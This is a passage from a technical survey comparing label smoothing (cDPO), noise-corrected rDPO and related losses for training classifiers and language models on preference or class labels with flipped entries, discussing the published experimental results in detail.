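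Overcorrection did less harm on other datasets. On Splice, a small two-class dataset with 20% flips, theory suggests r = −0.67 if r* is zero, but the best results came from rates between −4 and −8, which correspond to rDPO with an assumed flip rate of 0.40 to 0.44. At such rates the corrected loss is almost a straight line, because multiplying the rDPO loss by 1−2ε gives (1−2ε)ℓ(z) − εz, and the first term vanishes as ε approaches 1/2. Random flips change only the scale of a straight-line loss, since averaging −z over flips at rate ρ gives −(1−2ρ)z. Patrini and colleagues tried this "unhinged" loss, which needs no flip rate. It has no minimum, so they added a layer that keeps the network's outputs within a limited range. Researchers are still looking for losses that tolerate flips when the rate is unknown, as in *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026).

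Positive smoothing did best on several datasets when few labels were wrong. On the two-class Image dataset it stayed ahead with up to 30% of labels flipped, with an accuracy of 0.946 against 0.936 for the best negative rate, and fell behind at 40%. On CIFAR-10 with 20% random noise, the best positive and negative rates practically tied at 88.88% and 88.94%, while plain training reached 85.08%. With 60% noise, the best negative rate reached 77.42% and the best positive rate 74.21%, which was worse than plain training.

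Positive and negative smoothing also performed similarly on real annotation errors. On the noisiest set of human labels for CIFAR-10, accuracy was 82.99% with the best negative rate, 82.76% with the best positive rate and 77.69% with cross-entropy. Backward correction reached 77.61% and forward correction 79.79%, but those two figures come from a public leaderboard, so the training recipes may differ. Recipes matter a good deal here. In the paper, replacing backward correction on CIFAR-10 with its approximate equivalent, negative smoothing, raised accuracy at 20% noise from 84.79% to 87.33%.

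### How smoothing can help despite its bias

Smoothing moves the optimum in the wrong direction, yet it improved accuracy in many of these runs. Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues investigated why in *Does label smoothing mitigate label noise?* (2020). They replaced 20% of the training labels with random ones in CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection. On ImageNet, plain training reached 70.86% accuracy, smoothing at most 71.55% and forward correction 73.35%. On the CIFAR datasets, smoothing clearly beat plain training. Backward correction did worse than plain training when the assumed noise rate was low and better when it was high.

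The improvement came mostly from examples with wrong labels. After plain training on CIFAR-100, the network assigned 39.9% of the mislabelled training images to their true class and reproduced the wrong label for 17.9%. With a smoothing rate of 0.2, these figures were 53.0% and 8.3%. Accuracy on the correctly labelled images also rose slightly, from 86.8% to 88.3%.

Lukasik and colleagues attribute this to regularisation. Smoothing penalises confident predictions, which has an effect similar to penalising large weights, and a network needs confident predictions to memorise a label that contradicts similar examples. Smoothing therefore helps in this way only when the network can memorise labels. With unlimited labels, memorisation is no longer a problem and only the bias from smoothing remains. The two findings are therefore consistent, but the best smoothing rate depends on the amount of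 data and the size of the network. *An Investigation of how Label Smoothing Affects Generalization* (2020) derives an optimal rate from a theory of this trade-off. *Variational Learning Induces Adaptive Label Smoothing* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) connects smoothing that adapts during training to variational learning, which trains a distribution over a network's weights instead of a single setting.

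Lukasik and colleagues also measured calibration error, the average gap between how confident the network is and how often it is right. On CIFAR-100 it was 0.111 for plain training. With an assumed noise rate of 0.2, almost exactly the true rate, it was 0.156 for smoothing, 0.165 for forward correction and 0.266 for backward correction. Backward correction would have recovered the clean probabilities with unlimited data, but it had the worst calibration of the four in a network that could memorise its training set.

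### One label per example

*Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (Liu, 2021) explains why a corrected loss depends on having several labels for similar examples. Suppose an example's true class is certain, and the example appears l times with an independent label each time. A network that memorises the corrected labels predicts a probability for each class that is further from 1/2 than that class's share of the observed labels, up to the limits of 0 and 1, as rDPO does on a single pair. This improves the prediction if most of the labels are right and worsens it if most are wrong. Smoothing pulls the share towards 1/2 and has the opposite effects.

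If 20% of labels are flipped, the chance that most of an example's labels are wrong is 20% with one label, 10% with three, 6% with five and 1% with eleven. Liu's general lower bound on this chance is unreliable for a single label, where it gives 57%. Liu is still right that correction nearly always helps on kinds of examples that appear often and can do harm on rare ones. Liu also shows that memorised errors on frequent examples do more damage to overall accuracy, so the examples that correction handles well also matter most for accuracy.

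Liu calls smoothing the safe choice when labels are few, but for a single label and 20% flips, that is true only under some measures of error. The corrected network and the smoothed one both favor the recorded label, so both are wrong 20% of the time. The corrected network becomes certain of that label, so the average probability it gives to the wrong class is 0.20. A network trained with cDPO at ε = 0.2 gives the recorded label a probability of 0.8, so its average is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. Smoothing does better on squared error, with 0.16 against 0.20, and far better on log-loss, which is unbounded when a network is certain of the wrong label.

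### When the training loss falls below zero

rDPO's loss is unbiased for any margin z that doesn't depend on whether the label flipped. A network that has memorised its labels breaks that condition, because it has a positive margin for every recorded label, including the flipped ones. Liu calls this the memorization paradox. Suppose a model has reached z = 4 on every recorded label when 20% of them are flipped. With ε = 0.2 the average rDPO training loss is then 0.018 − 1.333 = −1.315. The clean loss, which this is supposed to estimate, is 0.8 × 0.018 + 0.2 × 4.018 = 0.818. At z = 10 the training loss has fallen to −3.3 and the clean loss has risen to 2.0.

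The corrected loss can become extremely negative if the assumed flip rate is too high. On Waveform, another small two-class dataset, *To Smooth or Not?* reports an average loss of 0.180 for plain training on clean labels. With 10% of labels flipped, correcting for 10% flips gave 0.198, correcting for 20% gave −28, and correcting for 30% gave about −61,900.

Han, Niu and colleagues (2018), in *Pumpout*, identify these negative values as the cause of overfitting in backward correction and test two fixes. The simpler one sets a negative corrected loss to zero, so the example no longer contributes to the update. The other, which gives the paper its name, reverses the update on such examples and scales it down by a factor chosen on validation data. In 200-epoch runs (an epoch is one pass over the data) on handwritten digits, photographs and news text, the accuracy of ordinary backward correction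 often peaked early and then fell. With 45% of CIFAR-10 labels flipped to a neighbouring class, the reversed updates prevented this decline and gave higher final accuracy than the other two methods, while at 50% random flips the methods performed about equally. The formula printed in the paper sums corrected losses over classes, and that sum can't be negative for the flip patterns tested, so the code presumably applied the zero floor in some other way.

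Flooring the rDPO loss at zero for each pair separately would remove the correction along with the overfitting. With ε = 0.2, the loss on a recorded label reaches zero at a margin of about 0.97. Above that point, labels that agree with the model stop pushing the margin up, while labels that disagree still push it down. For a pair with p = 0.9 and 20% flips, the margin would therefore settle at 0.97, compared with 1.05 for plain DPO and 2.20 for clean labels.

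A floor on the average loss over a batch interferes less. At the right margin for that pair, rDPO's average loss is 0.325, so a floor at zero has no effect. The floor acts only when the average is negative, which a clean loss never is. By then the model has already memorised a good deal. A higher floor would act sooner, but setting it would require knowing how often the judges really disagree.

Patrini and colleagues suggest mixing T with the identity matrix before inverting it, which amounts to assuming fewer flips. With two classes, this is the same as lowering ε in rDPO. An equal mixture at ε = 0.2 gives rDPO with ε = 0.1 and reduces the coefficient of the linear term from 0.333 to 0.125. The loss still has no lower bound, but its gradient on memorised labels is smaller. Lowering ε also agrees with the earlier calculation that, with few labels, the best ε is below the true flip rate.

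A final remedy is to train with plain cross-entropy first. *To Smooth or Not?* did this for 120 epochs, then switched to the negative smoothing rate for 100 epochs, with a learning rate 100,000 times smaller than the initial one. On CIFAR-100 with 40% noise, a smoothing rate of −0.8 gave 57.45% accuracy with this warm-up and 22.63% without it. A positive rate of 0.4 gave 54.36% with the warm-up and 51.40% without it. The good results for negative smoothing on CIFAR therefore come from a small late adjustment to a network that had already learned from uncorrected labels.

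### What carries over to language models

The same noise level distorts preference labels more than CIFAR-10 labels. When 20% of CIFAR-10 labels are wrong and the errors are spread evenly, each wrong class gets only about 2% of the labels, whereas in a preference pair the whole 20% goes to the one wrong answer. Random noise of 20% over ten classes multiplies the distance from an even split by 0.78, the same as 11% flips in a preference pair. Preference data with 20% flips are closer to CIFAR-10 with 36% noise. The nearest test in *To Smooth or Not?* is at 40% noise, where accuracy was 84.52% with the best negative smoothing rate, 82.11% with the best positive rate and 80.42% with plain training.

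Liu's argument about rare examples applies directly, since preference datasets usually have one label per pair. The overfitting results apply less directly, because CIFAR networks are typically trained from random weights for 200 passes over the data, whereas preference training makes a few passes with a model that already has useful internal features. With fewer passes, rDPO's loss has less time to go far below zero. There is also less memorisation for smoothing to prevent, so cDPO's bias should matter more.

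The reference model provides something like a warm-up, since the three losses initially move the model in the same direction. But it doesn't limit the margins later, and the very large log-ratio gaps in the Qwen3-8B runs show that ordinary preference training can increase them greatly.

The classifier experiment that most resembles preference training is by Patrini and colleagues, who fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained network for ten epochs on Clothing1M, a million clothing photographs with naturally noisy labels. They estimated the noise matrix from images with both clean and noisy labels. Accuracy was 68.94% with cross-entropy, 69.13% with backward correction and 69.84% with forward correction. Backward correction did no harm here, but neither correction helped much. A modest set of clean labels raised accuracy far more than the choice of loss did. Training on 50,000 clean images alone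 gave 75.19%, and fine-tuning the forward-corrected network on those images gave 80.38%.

Accuracy is also a less useful measure for language models. A classifier's accuracy depends only on which class it ranks highest, so a network can be much too confident without losing accuracy. This is why negative rates as extreme as −8 could give the best accuracy on Splice. In a language model, the size of the margin changes how often each answer appears. A rate of −8 is equivalent to an assumed flip rate of 0.44, and at that rate a preference pair with p = 0.9 and 20% flips has no finite optimal margin under rDPO. The calibration results on CIFAR-100, where backward correction had the largest calibration error, are therefore more relevant to text generation than the accuracy scores.

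## Language-model experiments with random flips at a known rate

Three research groups have trained language models with both cDPO and rDPO on preference pairs whose labels they had flipped at random. In all three experiments, rDPO did better than plain DPO and cDPO did worse, as the limits with unlimited data predict. But models in these experiments score higher for moving far from the reference model and lose little for margins that are too large. The results are therefore better evidence that rDPO undoes the shrinkage caused by flips than that it stops at the right margin.

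### Film reviews with 40% of labels flipped

The first test, by Chowdhury and colleagues, used GPT-2-large, a small OpenAI model from 2019, which they fine-tuned on IMDb film reviews. The model had to continue the first 20 tokens of a review in a positive tone. It wrote four continuations for each opening, which make six pairs, and a separate sentiment classifier scored each continuation. Chowdhury and colleagues treated these scores as the true reward. They kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, labelled the higher-scoring review as better, and used 10,000 pairs for training. They then flipped labels with probability 0.4 and trained each method for 1,000 steps of 16 pairs, or 1.6 passes over the data. They use ε for both the injected flip rate and the loss setting, so cDPO and rDPO presumably used 0.4.

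Before the flips, the higher-scoring review always won. Every pair therefore had p = 1, and clean labels give no finite best margin. After the flips, 60% of recorded labels favour the better review, and each loss has a different best margin. The test also included IPO and SLiC, whose hinge loss is max(0, 1−z). Under SLiC, correct labels push the margin up and flipped ones push it down with equal force until the margin reaches 1, where the correct labels stop pushing. The table sets the best margins, which follow from the formulas, beside the mean reward that the trained models earned:

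| Method | Best margin with 40% flips | Reward after 200 steps | After 400 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rDPO | none, grows without limit | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| SLiC | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| DPO | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| IPO | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| cDPO | 0.08 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| DPO on clean labels | none, grows without limit | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The final rewards follow the same order as the best margins, except for IPO and cDPO, whose rewards differ by 0.01 and whose best margins are almost equal. cDPO's reward was 0.84 after 200 steps and didn't rise afterwards, so it had probably settled near its limit. Its low score therefore doesn't seem to come from slow training, even though its gradient weights are small at ε = 0.4.

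The standard deviations in the paper measure the spread among reviews, not among repeated training runs. DPO's is 0.32, which is what a mix of 88% ones and 12% zeros would give. The mean reward is therefore roughly the share of reviews that the classifier rates as positive, so about 12% of DPO's reviews were negative, compared with 17% of cDPO's. This gap could be partly chance, since DPO's mean reward fell to 0.72 before recovering to 0.88, although cDPO was behind DPO at four of the five checkpoints.

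Several features of the test favour rDPO. The best margin on clean labels is infinite, so rDPO can't overshoot it, and setting ε too high would have done no harm. The mean reward can't exceed 1 and leaves out the penalty for drifting from the reference model, which is part of DPO's objective, so a model that wrote the same glowing review every time would score perfectly. The filter also removed the close pairs, on which the correction mostly adds variance.

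Sentiment is also an easy target. rDPO reached 0.99 after 200 steps and 3,200 pairs. At this flip rate, the factor 1/(1−2ε)² is 25, so those pairs are equivalent to about 128 clean ones. A task that can be learned from so few examples doesn't test whether rDPO can handle the extra variance when preferences are complicated.

In the second version of the experiment, Chowdhury and colleagues used the older two-stage method, training a separate reward model on the flipped labels and then training GPT-2-large on its scores with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The mean reward was 0.78 when the reward model was trained with the ordinary loss, 0.87 with the smoothed loss and 0.94 with the corrected loss, compared with 0.99 on clean labels. Smoothing helped here, although the same amount of smoothing hurt in DPO.

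Smoothing's bias shrinks the reward differences, so it can't explain this improvement. One possible reason is that smoothing kept the reward model from memorising individual flipped labels, as it did for the image classifiers. Another is that many PPO implementations rescale the rewards, which would remove the shrinkage and leave only the ordering. DPO has no such step. The result comes from one set of runs on one task, but it suggests that findings about smoothed reward models don't carry over to cDPO.

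### UltraFeedback with 10% to 30% of labels flipped

In October 2026, Luo and colleagues ran a more demanding test alongside their simulation. They took 19,852 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which an AI model rated answers to general questions and instructions, and flipped 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Every method used β = 0.01, and cDPO and rDPO were given the true flip rate. The benchmark and evaluation code came from *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026), whose proposed method Luo and colleagues included in the comparison.

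After training, each model answered 2,000 prompts. A reward model called Skywork-Reward-V2 compared the answers with those of a model that plain DPO had trained on unflipped labels for the same two passes over the data. A win rate of 50 means that the two models did equally well, with ties counting as half a win. Luo and colleagues also measured preference accuracy on clean test pairs. The table gives averages over three training runs, in percent:

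| Method | Win rate, 10% flips | 20% | 30% | Accuracy, 10% flips | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cDPO | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 | 65.6 | 66.0 | 66.9 |
| DPO | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 | 65.5 | 64.8 | 65.3 |
| rDPO | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 | 65.3 | 64.2 | 64.3 |
| RW-DPO | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 | 64.3 | 63.4 | 61.2 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 | 63.6 | 62.7 | 61.0 |

rDPO's lead over DPO is 3.5, 4.9 and 5.5 points, and the standard deviations across runs are at most 1.8, so the lead is unlikely to be chance. rDPO recovers about 85% of what plain DPO loses at 10% flips, 59% at 20% and 35% at 30%. A declining share is what the theory leads one to expect, since the correction removes the bias but can't restore the lost information. By the factor 1/(1−2ε)², the 19,852 pairs are worth roughly 12,700 clean pairs at 10% flips, 7,100 at 20% and 3,200 at 30%.

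The choice of loss mattered only in the second pass over the data. After the first pass, average win rates over the three flip rates were nearly tied, at 30.4 for rDPO, 30.0 for DPO and 29.3 for cDPO. At β = 0.01, a margin of 1 requires a log-ratio gap of 100, so most margins were probably still small after those 310 updates. When margins are small, the methods differ mainly in step size, and the benchmark's optimiser, AdamW, cancels most of that difference by rescaling the updates.

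At 10% and 20% flips, ranking the methods by accuracy gives the exact reverse of ranking them by win rate, and at 30% only RW-DPO and PLC-DPO break this pattern. With 30% of labels flipped, cDPO orders 66.9% of clean pairs correctly, about the same as DPO trained on clean labels (66.7%), but it wins only 29.9% of comparisons against that model. The high accuracy is consistent with the classifier experiments, in which smoothing kept networks from memorising wrong labels. The low win rate is consistent with cDPO's limit, since shrunken margins change the model's answers less.

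Luo and colleagues conclude that accuracy doesn't track the quality of the generated text here. The figures are also consistent with the win rate mostly measuring how far training has moved the model. On this benchmark, the starting model is much weaker than any trained one. In Cho and colleagues' results, the starting model wins 21.6% of comparisons against plain DPO trained for one pass. In Luo and colleagues' results, a second pass on clean labels raises DPO's win rate from 37.8% to 50.0%. When models are this far from their best, any method that moves them further will look better, whether or not it estimates the judges' preferences more accurately.

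β controls the same distance, and every method used 0.01, so plain DPO might have closed some of the gap with a lower β of its own. A user who keeps β fixed does get the better model from rDPO, but the comparison doesn't show that rDPO would beat a plain DPO run with a well-chosen β.

The "true rate" in this test counts only the flips that Luo and colleagues added. Cho and colleagues found that a reward model from the same Skywork family disagrees with 22.9% of the original UltraFeedback labels. Many of those disagreements must be close calls, and some may be mistakes by the reward model. But if others are errors in the labels, ε = ρ was too low and rDPO corrected for only part of the noise.

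### Summaries and dialogue

Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, tested larger models on human judgements. They trained Llama-2-7B with LoRA for one pass on two datasets, TL;DR (summaries of Reddit posts) and HH-RLHF (Anthropic's dialogue data), flipping 20%, 30% or 40% of the labels. GPT-5.1 then compared each model's answers to 800 prompts with those of a plain DPO model, presumably one trained on the same flipped labels.

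Qu and colleagues count only outright wins in their win rates, which makes the figures look low because many comparisons are ties. At 20% flips on the summaries, for example, cDPO won 14% of comparisons, lost 36% and tied the rest. They also report a score that adds the difference between wins and losses to 1. Half of that score is the win rate with ties counted as half a win, which is the measure Luo and colleagues use. On this scale plain DPO is at 50:

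| Flip rate | cDPO, summaries | rDPO, summaries | cDPO, dialogue | rDPO, dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 39.1 | 66.4 | 39.6 | 62.6 |
| 30% | 37.8 | 70.7 | 39.6 | 66.3 |
| 40% | 42.6 | 70.6 | 45.4 | 61.1 |

The ranking is the same as in the other two experiments, and the gaps are larger. Qu and colleagues describe cDPO as smoothing the labels by the noise rate, which suggests that the methods received the injected rate, as in the other tests. IPO again scored close to cDPO, between 29 and 44. Both losses are minimized at small margins when many labels are wrong, so this result also fits the idea that judges prefer models that have moved further.

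cDPO's score rises towards 50 at 40% flips because more of its comparisons end in ties, 63% on the summaries compared with 50% at the lowest flip rate. The method isn't improving. With so many wrong labels, plain DPO also moves little from the reference model, so the two models write increasingly similar answers.

It is less clear why one pass was enough to separate the methods here but not on UltraFeedback. The margins may have grown faster here.

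Cho and colleagues got results consistent with these without injecting any flips. They trained three models on the original UltraFeedback labels and compared cDPO with plain DPO on seven sets of prompts per model. cDPO scored below 50 in 18 of the 21 comparisons. Each comparison rests on a single training run, and some sets have only 80 prompts. Still, lower scores for cDPO are expected, because smoothing shrinks the margins whether or not any labels are wrong.

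### Methods that judge each pair separately

RW-DPO and PLC-DPO performed no worse as the share of flipped labels grew. In Luo and colleagues' test, both averaged about 54 across the three flip rates, compared with 45.3 for rDPO. Neither needs to know the flip rate, and both use the model's margin on a pair as evidence about the pair's label. RW-DPO gives less weight to labels that conflict with this margin. PLC-DPO gives each pair a weight for each of three states, "clean", "flip" and "tie". It then trains on the recorded label, on the reversed label, and towards a small margin, in proportion to those weights.

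Much of the advantage of PLC-DPO and RW-DPO does not depend on the flips that Luo and colleagues added. On unflipped labels PLC-DPO scored 53.8 and RW-DPO 52.8, against 50.0 for plain DPO. After one pass the gap was wider, with 48.5 and 48.8 against 37.8. Luo and colleagues also measured the share of each method's correction that fell on flipped pairs. For RW-DPO it was 26%, 43% and 51% at flip rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. For PLC-DPO it equaled the flip rate each time, as it would if the correction were spread at random. The two methods had the same win rates, so finding the flipped labels can't be the main reason for those rates.

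Cho and colleagues report better detection in their own runs. With 20% of labels flipped, PLC-DPO gave the "flip" state an average weight of 0.47 on flipped pairs and 0.20 on the others. On clean pairs, a high "flip" weight also predicted that the Skywork reward model would disagree with the dataset's label, scoring 0.78 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The same reward model judges the win rates, so PLC-DPO may gain by discounting labels that the judge would have reversed, which would help with or without added flips.

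Flipped labels are hard to spot from the DPO loss until the model has nearly converged. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) calculate in *ROPO* how close a DPO model must be to its optimum before a correct label is sure to have a lower loss than a flipped one. If judges favour the better answer 60% of the time and 30% of labels flip, the model's predicted probabilities must be within 4 percentage points of their final values, which is hard to achieve in the middle of training. Liang and colleagues change the loss so that labels the model strongly contradicts get less weight instead of more. They consider label smoothing a marginal remedy because the flipped pairs stay in the training data.

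Qu and colleagues' method trains a small network to set the weight of each pair. On the summaries with 20% flips, the average weight was 0.72 for unflipped pairs and 0.33 for flipped ones. On the dialogue data with 40% flips, the averages were 0.52 and 0.50, so the weights barely distinguished the two groups. The method's lead over rDPO on dialogue shrank accordingly, from 72.4 against 62.6 with 20% flips to 62.0 against 61.1 with 40%, counting ties as half.

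A simpler version in the same paper bears directly on the losses in this comparison. Instead of training a network, it multiplies each pair's DPO loss by σ(z), the model's probability for the recorded label. The gradient weight is then σ(z)σ(−z), if σ(z) counts as a constant during the update, as it does in Qu and colleagues' algorithm. The exact noisy-label likelihood has a weight proportional to this when ε approaches 1/2. The simple version therefore behaves much like the exact likelihood with a very high assumed flip rate:

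| Flip rate | Fixed σ(z) weight, summaries | rDPO, summaries | Fixed σ(z) weight, dialogue | rDPO, dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 72.1 | 66.4 | 72.5 | 62.6 |
| 30% | 76.5 | 70.7 | 74.7 | 66.3 |
| 40% | 68.3 | 70.6 | 60.0 | 61.1 |

The fixed weight beats rDPO by six to ten points at the two lower flip rates and trails it slightly at 40%. Patrini and colleagues found a similar advantage for forward correction, the classifier version of the exact likelihood, and Luo and colleagues found a smaller one in their simulation. The three experiments don't include the exact likelihood, so this evidence is indirect. The fixed weight has no finite best margin on any pair where the recorded labels favour one answer, so it is another method that does well even though its target margin is far above the true one.

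### Results under the wrong name

One set of published results, from Cho and colleagues, seems to contradict the ranking. They included a baseline called "rDPO" in tests with flipped labels. In the first, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on UltraFeedback and compared each method's answers to 80 prompts with those of DPO trained on clean labels. "rDPO" scored 49.4, 46.9, 35.0 and 26.9 at flip rates of 5%, 10%, 20% and 30%, the lowest of the six methods at the two highest rates. The second test used two other datasets and compared each method with plain DPO trained on the same flipped labels. "rDPO" scored between 40 and 48, the lowest in each column of the results table.

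The row may not be robust DPO. Cho and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Park and colleagues for this baseline, *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, which is about DPO models' tendency to write longer answers. They cite Chowdhury and colleagues elsewhere, when they describe earlier work on noisy labels. Luo and colleagues used the same benchmark code, cited Chowdhury and colleagues for their rDPO runs, and found rDPO ahead of DPO at every flip rate after two passes. Even if Cho and colleagues did run robust DPO, they used a single fixed recipe for each method across datasets, so the assumed rate could not have matched both 20% and 30% flips.

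*Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* prints cDPO's formula under rDPO's name. If the code behind such a paper matches its formula, a poor "rDPO" score is actually a poor score for label smoothing. A reader therefore needs to check the formula before attributing a result to either method.

In the 2024 version of Hugging Face's library, cDPO and robust DPO share the label_smoothing setting, and a separate option selects the loss. A researcher who sets label_smoothing to 0.2 but leaves the loss option at its default trains with cDPO, and may well believe that the run used robust DPO's noise-corrected loss.

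The error can show up in the training log. The DPO, cDPO and rDPO losses all start at 0.693, but with ε = 0.2 the average cDPO loss cannot fall below 0.50, the value it reaches when σ(z) = 0.8 for every recorded label. Only rDPO's average loss can drop below zero, as it does when a model memorises the training labels.

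## Language-model experiments with uneven or unknown flips

rDPO beat cDPO in all three experiments where researchers flipped labels at random and knew the rate. The ranking is less stable when flips depend on the answers, because then no single ε is right for every pair. It is also less certain on ordinary datasets, where nobody knows how many labels are wrong. In the most detailed test of uneven flips, cDPO won more comparisons on one dataset and rDPO on the other.

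### Flips that depend on the answers

In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu and colleagues used a logistic model to decide which labels to flip. The model gives each pair a score between 0 and 1 based on features of its two answers, mainly their average length and the difference in length. They set the model's weights so that about 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of pairs scored above 0.8, then flipped the labels of those pairs and no others. The true flip rate is therefore 0 or 1 for each pair, and an overall rate such as 20% is an average over the dataset.

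Suppose 90% of judges prefer A on every pair, a fifth of the pairs have reversed labels, and the user sets ε = 0.2. If the model can tell the reversed pairs from the others, each loss has two limits:

| Loss | Probability for A, ordinary pair | Probability for A, reversed pair | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.128 |
| cDPO | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.102 |
| rDPO | tends to 1 | tends to 0 | 0.170 |

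With all three losses, the model learns the wrong preference on reversed pairs. It learns it least strongly with cDPO, which therefore has the smallest error. If the model can't tell reversed pairs from the others, it gives them all the same margin. The recorded share is then 0.74, as with random flips, and rDPO recovers 0.90 exactly. The best loss therefore depends on whether the model learns which pairs have reversed labels.

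Xu and colleagues' method, flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO), uses the exact noisy-label likelihood with a separate estimated flip rate for each pair. If the estimate exceeds 1/2, the loss treats the label as reversed. cDPO and rDPO can't do this because they apply one ε below 1/2 to every pair.

They trained Pythia-1B, a small open model, for one pass over each of two datasets. From UltraFeedback they kept the 42,400 pairs with a clear difference in score. The other dataset, HH_Golden, is a version of Anthropic's dialogue data in which the preferred and rejected answers come from noticeably different distributions. DeepSeek-V3 compared each trained model's answers to 1,000 prompts with those of the starting model, counting ties as half a win. These are the results on UltraFeedback, in percent:

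| Flipped pairs | Win rate: DPO | cDPO | rDPO | Accuracy: DPO | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67.0 | 66.7 | 65.6 | 68.2 | 67.2 | 70.1 |
| 10% | 60.1 | 67.8 | 56.7 | 61.8 | 62.6 | 65.9 |
| 20% | 56.4 | 66.1 | 54.9 | 58.6 | 59.0 | 61.7 |
| 30% | 64.7 | 66.6 | 57.9 | 55.4 | 56.7 | 56.9 |
| 40% | 64.4 | 67.1 | 57.8 | 51.9 | 53.9 | 47.7 |

cDPO's win rate is 9 to 11 points above rDPO's at every positive flip rate, and plain DPO is always between them, which is the order in the error calculation above. Accuracy gives a different ranking. rDPO orders the most clean pairs correctly at up to 30% flips, although its lead at 30% is negligible, and at 40% it does worse than chance.

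The results on HH_Golden look quite different:

| Flipped pairs | Win rate: DPO | cDPO | rDPO | Accuracy: DPO | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87.0 | 88.4 | 77.3 | 98.9 | 99.2 | 96.8 |
| 10% | 34.1 | 57.0 | 82.8 | 93.5 | 93.2 | 96.7 |
| 20% | 30.0 | 62.3 | 53.6 | 83.5 | 82.5 | 87.8 |
| 30% | 21.1 | 37.8 | 58.1 | 73.3 | 73.3 | 73.7 |
| 40% | 26.9 | 49.1 | 54.1 | 58.6 | 60.9 | 56.8 |

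rDPO wins more often at 10%, 30% and 40% flips, and cDPO at 20%. With 10% of labels reversed, plain DPO already loses two thirds of its comparisons with the model it started from.

Both sets of win rates are noisy. A sample of 1,000 prompts gives a standard error of up to 1.6 points, and training adds more variation. On UltraFeedback, DPO's win rate falls to 56% with 20% of labels flipped and then rises to 65% with 30% flipped, a rise that more wrong labels can't explain. The accuracies are averages over five random draws of test pairs, not five training runs.

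The gaps were smaller on larger models, where GPT-4o was the judge. These are the results on UltraFeedback:

| Model and flip rate | Win rate: DPO | cDPO | rDPO | Accuracy: DPO | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, 20% | 62.9 | 64.5 | 59.8 | 73.9 | 75.2 | 74.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 40% | 56.1 | 56.1 | 55.9 | 65.0 | 65.7 | 64.0 |
| Mistral-7B, 20% | 45.8 | 47.8 | 44.8 | 71.4 | 73.0 | 72.0 |
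| Mistral-7B, 40% | 35.4 | 34.6 | 36.7 | 62.1 | 63.2 | 63.1 |

cDPO leads rDPO by 3 to 5 points at 20% flips, and at 40% the two are within about 2 points of each other.

It is hard to judge how fair these comparisons are because Xu and colleagues don't give ε or β for either method. Appendix E lists only batch sizes, learning rates, numbers of passes and LoRA settings. Both methods are plain DPO when ε = 0, yet in the 0% column for HH_Golden, rDPO's win rate is 10 points below DPO's. Unless runs vary by that much, Xu and colleagues used a positive ε even when they had flipped no labels.

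FA-DPO did better than both. On HH_Golden its accuracy stayed above 98% at every flip rate, and its win rate was between 79% and 89%. The test favoured FA-DPO because it estimated the flips with the same kind of logistic model that had produced them, although it could use only the length features. Without a first stage of plain DPO training, its accuracy at 20% flips was 77% to 85%, compared with 97% to 99% with that stage.

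### Models that learn the reversed labels

The drop in accuracy is about what one would expect if the models learned the reversed labels as real preferences. Suppose a model orders a share a of pairs correctly after clean training. If it reverses its order on a share ρ of the test pairs, its accuracy falls to a − ρ(2a − 1). This assumes that the flipping rule would also pick out a share ρ of the test pairs. Plain DPO's accuracy compares with this prediction as follows:

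| Flipped pairs | UltraFeedback, predicted | UltraFeedback, measured | HH_Golden, predicted | HH_Golden, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64.6 | 61.8 | 89.1 | 93.5 |
| 20% | 60.9 | 58.6 | 79.3 | 83.5 |
| 30% | 57.3 | 55.4 | 69.6 | 73.3 |
| 40% | 53.6 | 51.9 | 59.8 | 58.6 |

All measured values are within 5 points of the prediction. The UltraFeedback prediction is slightly off even at 0%, because that run used the full, unfiltered training set. Random flips have a much smaller effect on accuracy. In Luo and colleagues' test, flipping 30% of labels at random lowered DPO's accuracy only from 66.7% to 65.3%. Uneven flips change which answer the model prefers, and no single ε can correct that.

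Chowdhury and colleagues argue that rDPO moves the model in the right direction on average because fewer than half the labels flip. In Xu and colleagues' design, that condition holds for the whole dataset but not for the pairs above the threshold, where every label is wrong.

### Labels biased towards long or harmful answers

Xu and colleagues' length features don't depend on which answer is longer, so their flips aren't designed to favour long answers. *One Goal, Many Challenges* (Afzali, Afsharrad and colleagues, 2025) tested a bias that always favours the same kind of answer. It models the recorded labels as a mixture, in which some follow the judges' real preferences and others follow a biased rule. In the length test, the rule marks the longer answer as better. The flip rate is lower than the share of biased labels, because judges sometimes prefer the longer answer anyway.

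They trained Llama-2-7B on UltraFeedback for three passes, and GPT-4 compared the answers to 150 prompts with those of the starting model. Lengths are in tokens:

| Loss | Win rate, 30% biased | Average length | Win rate, 50% biased | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 36.2 | 407 | 35.5 | 418 |
| IPO | 45.2 | 372 | 43.3 | 426 |
| cDPO | 33.5 | 366 | 29.4 | 361 |
| rDPO | 57.0 | 450 | 58.3 | 472 |

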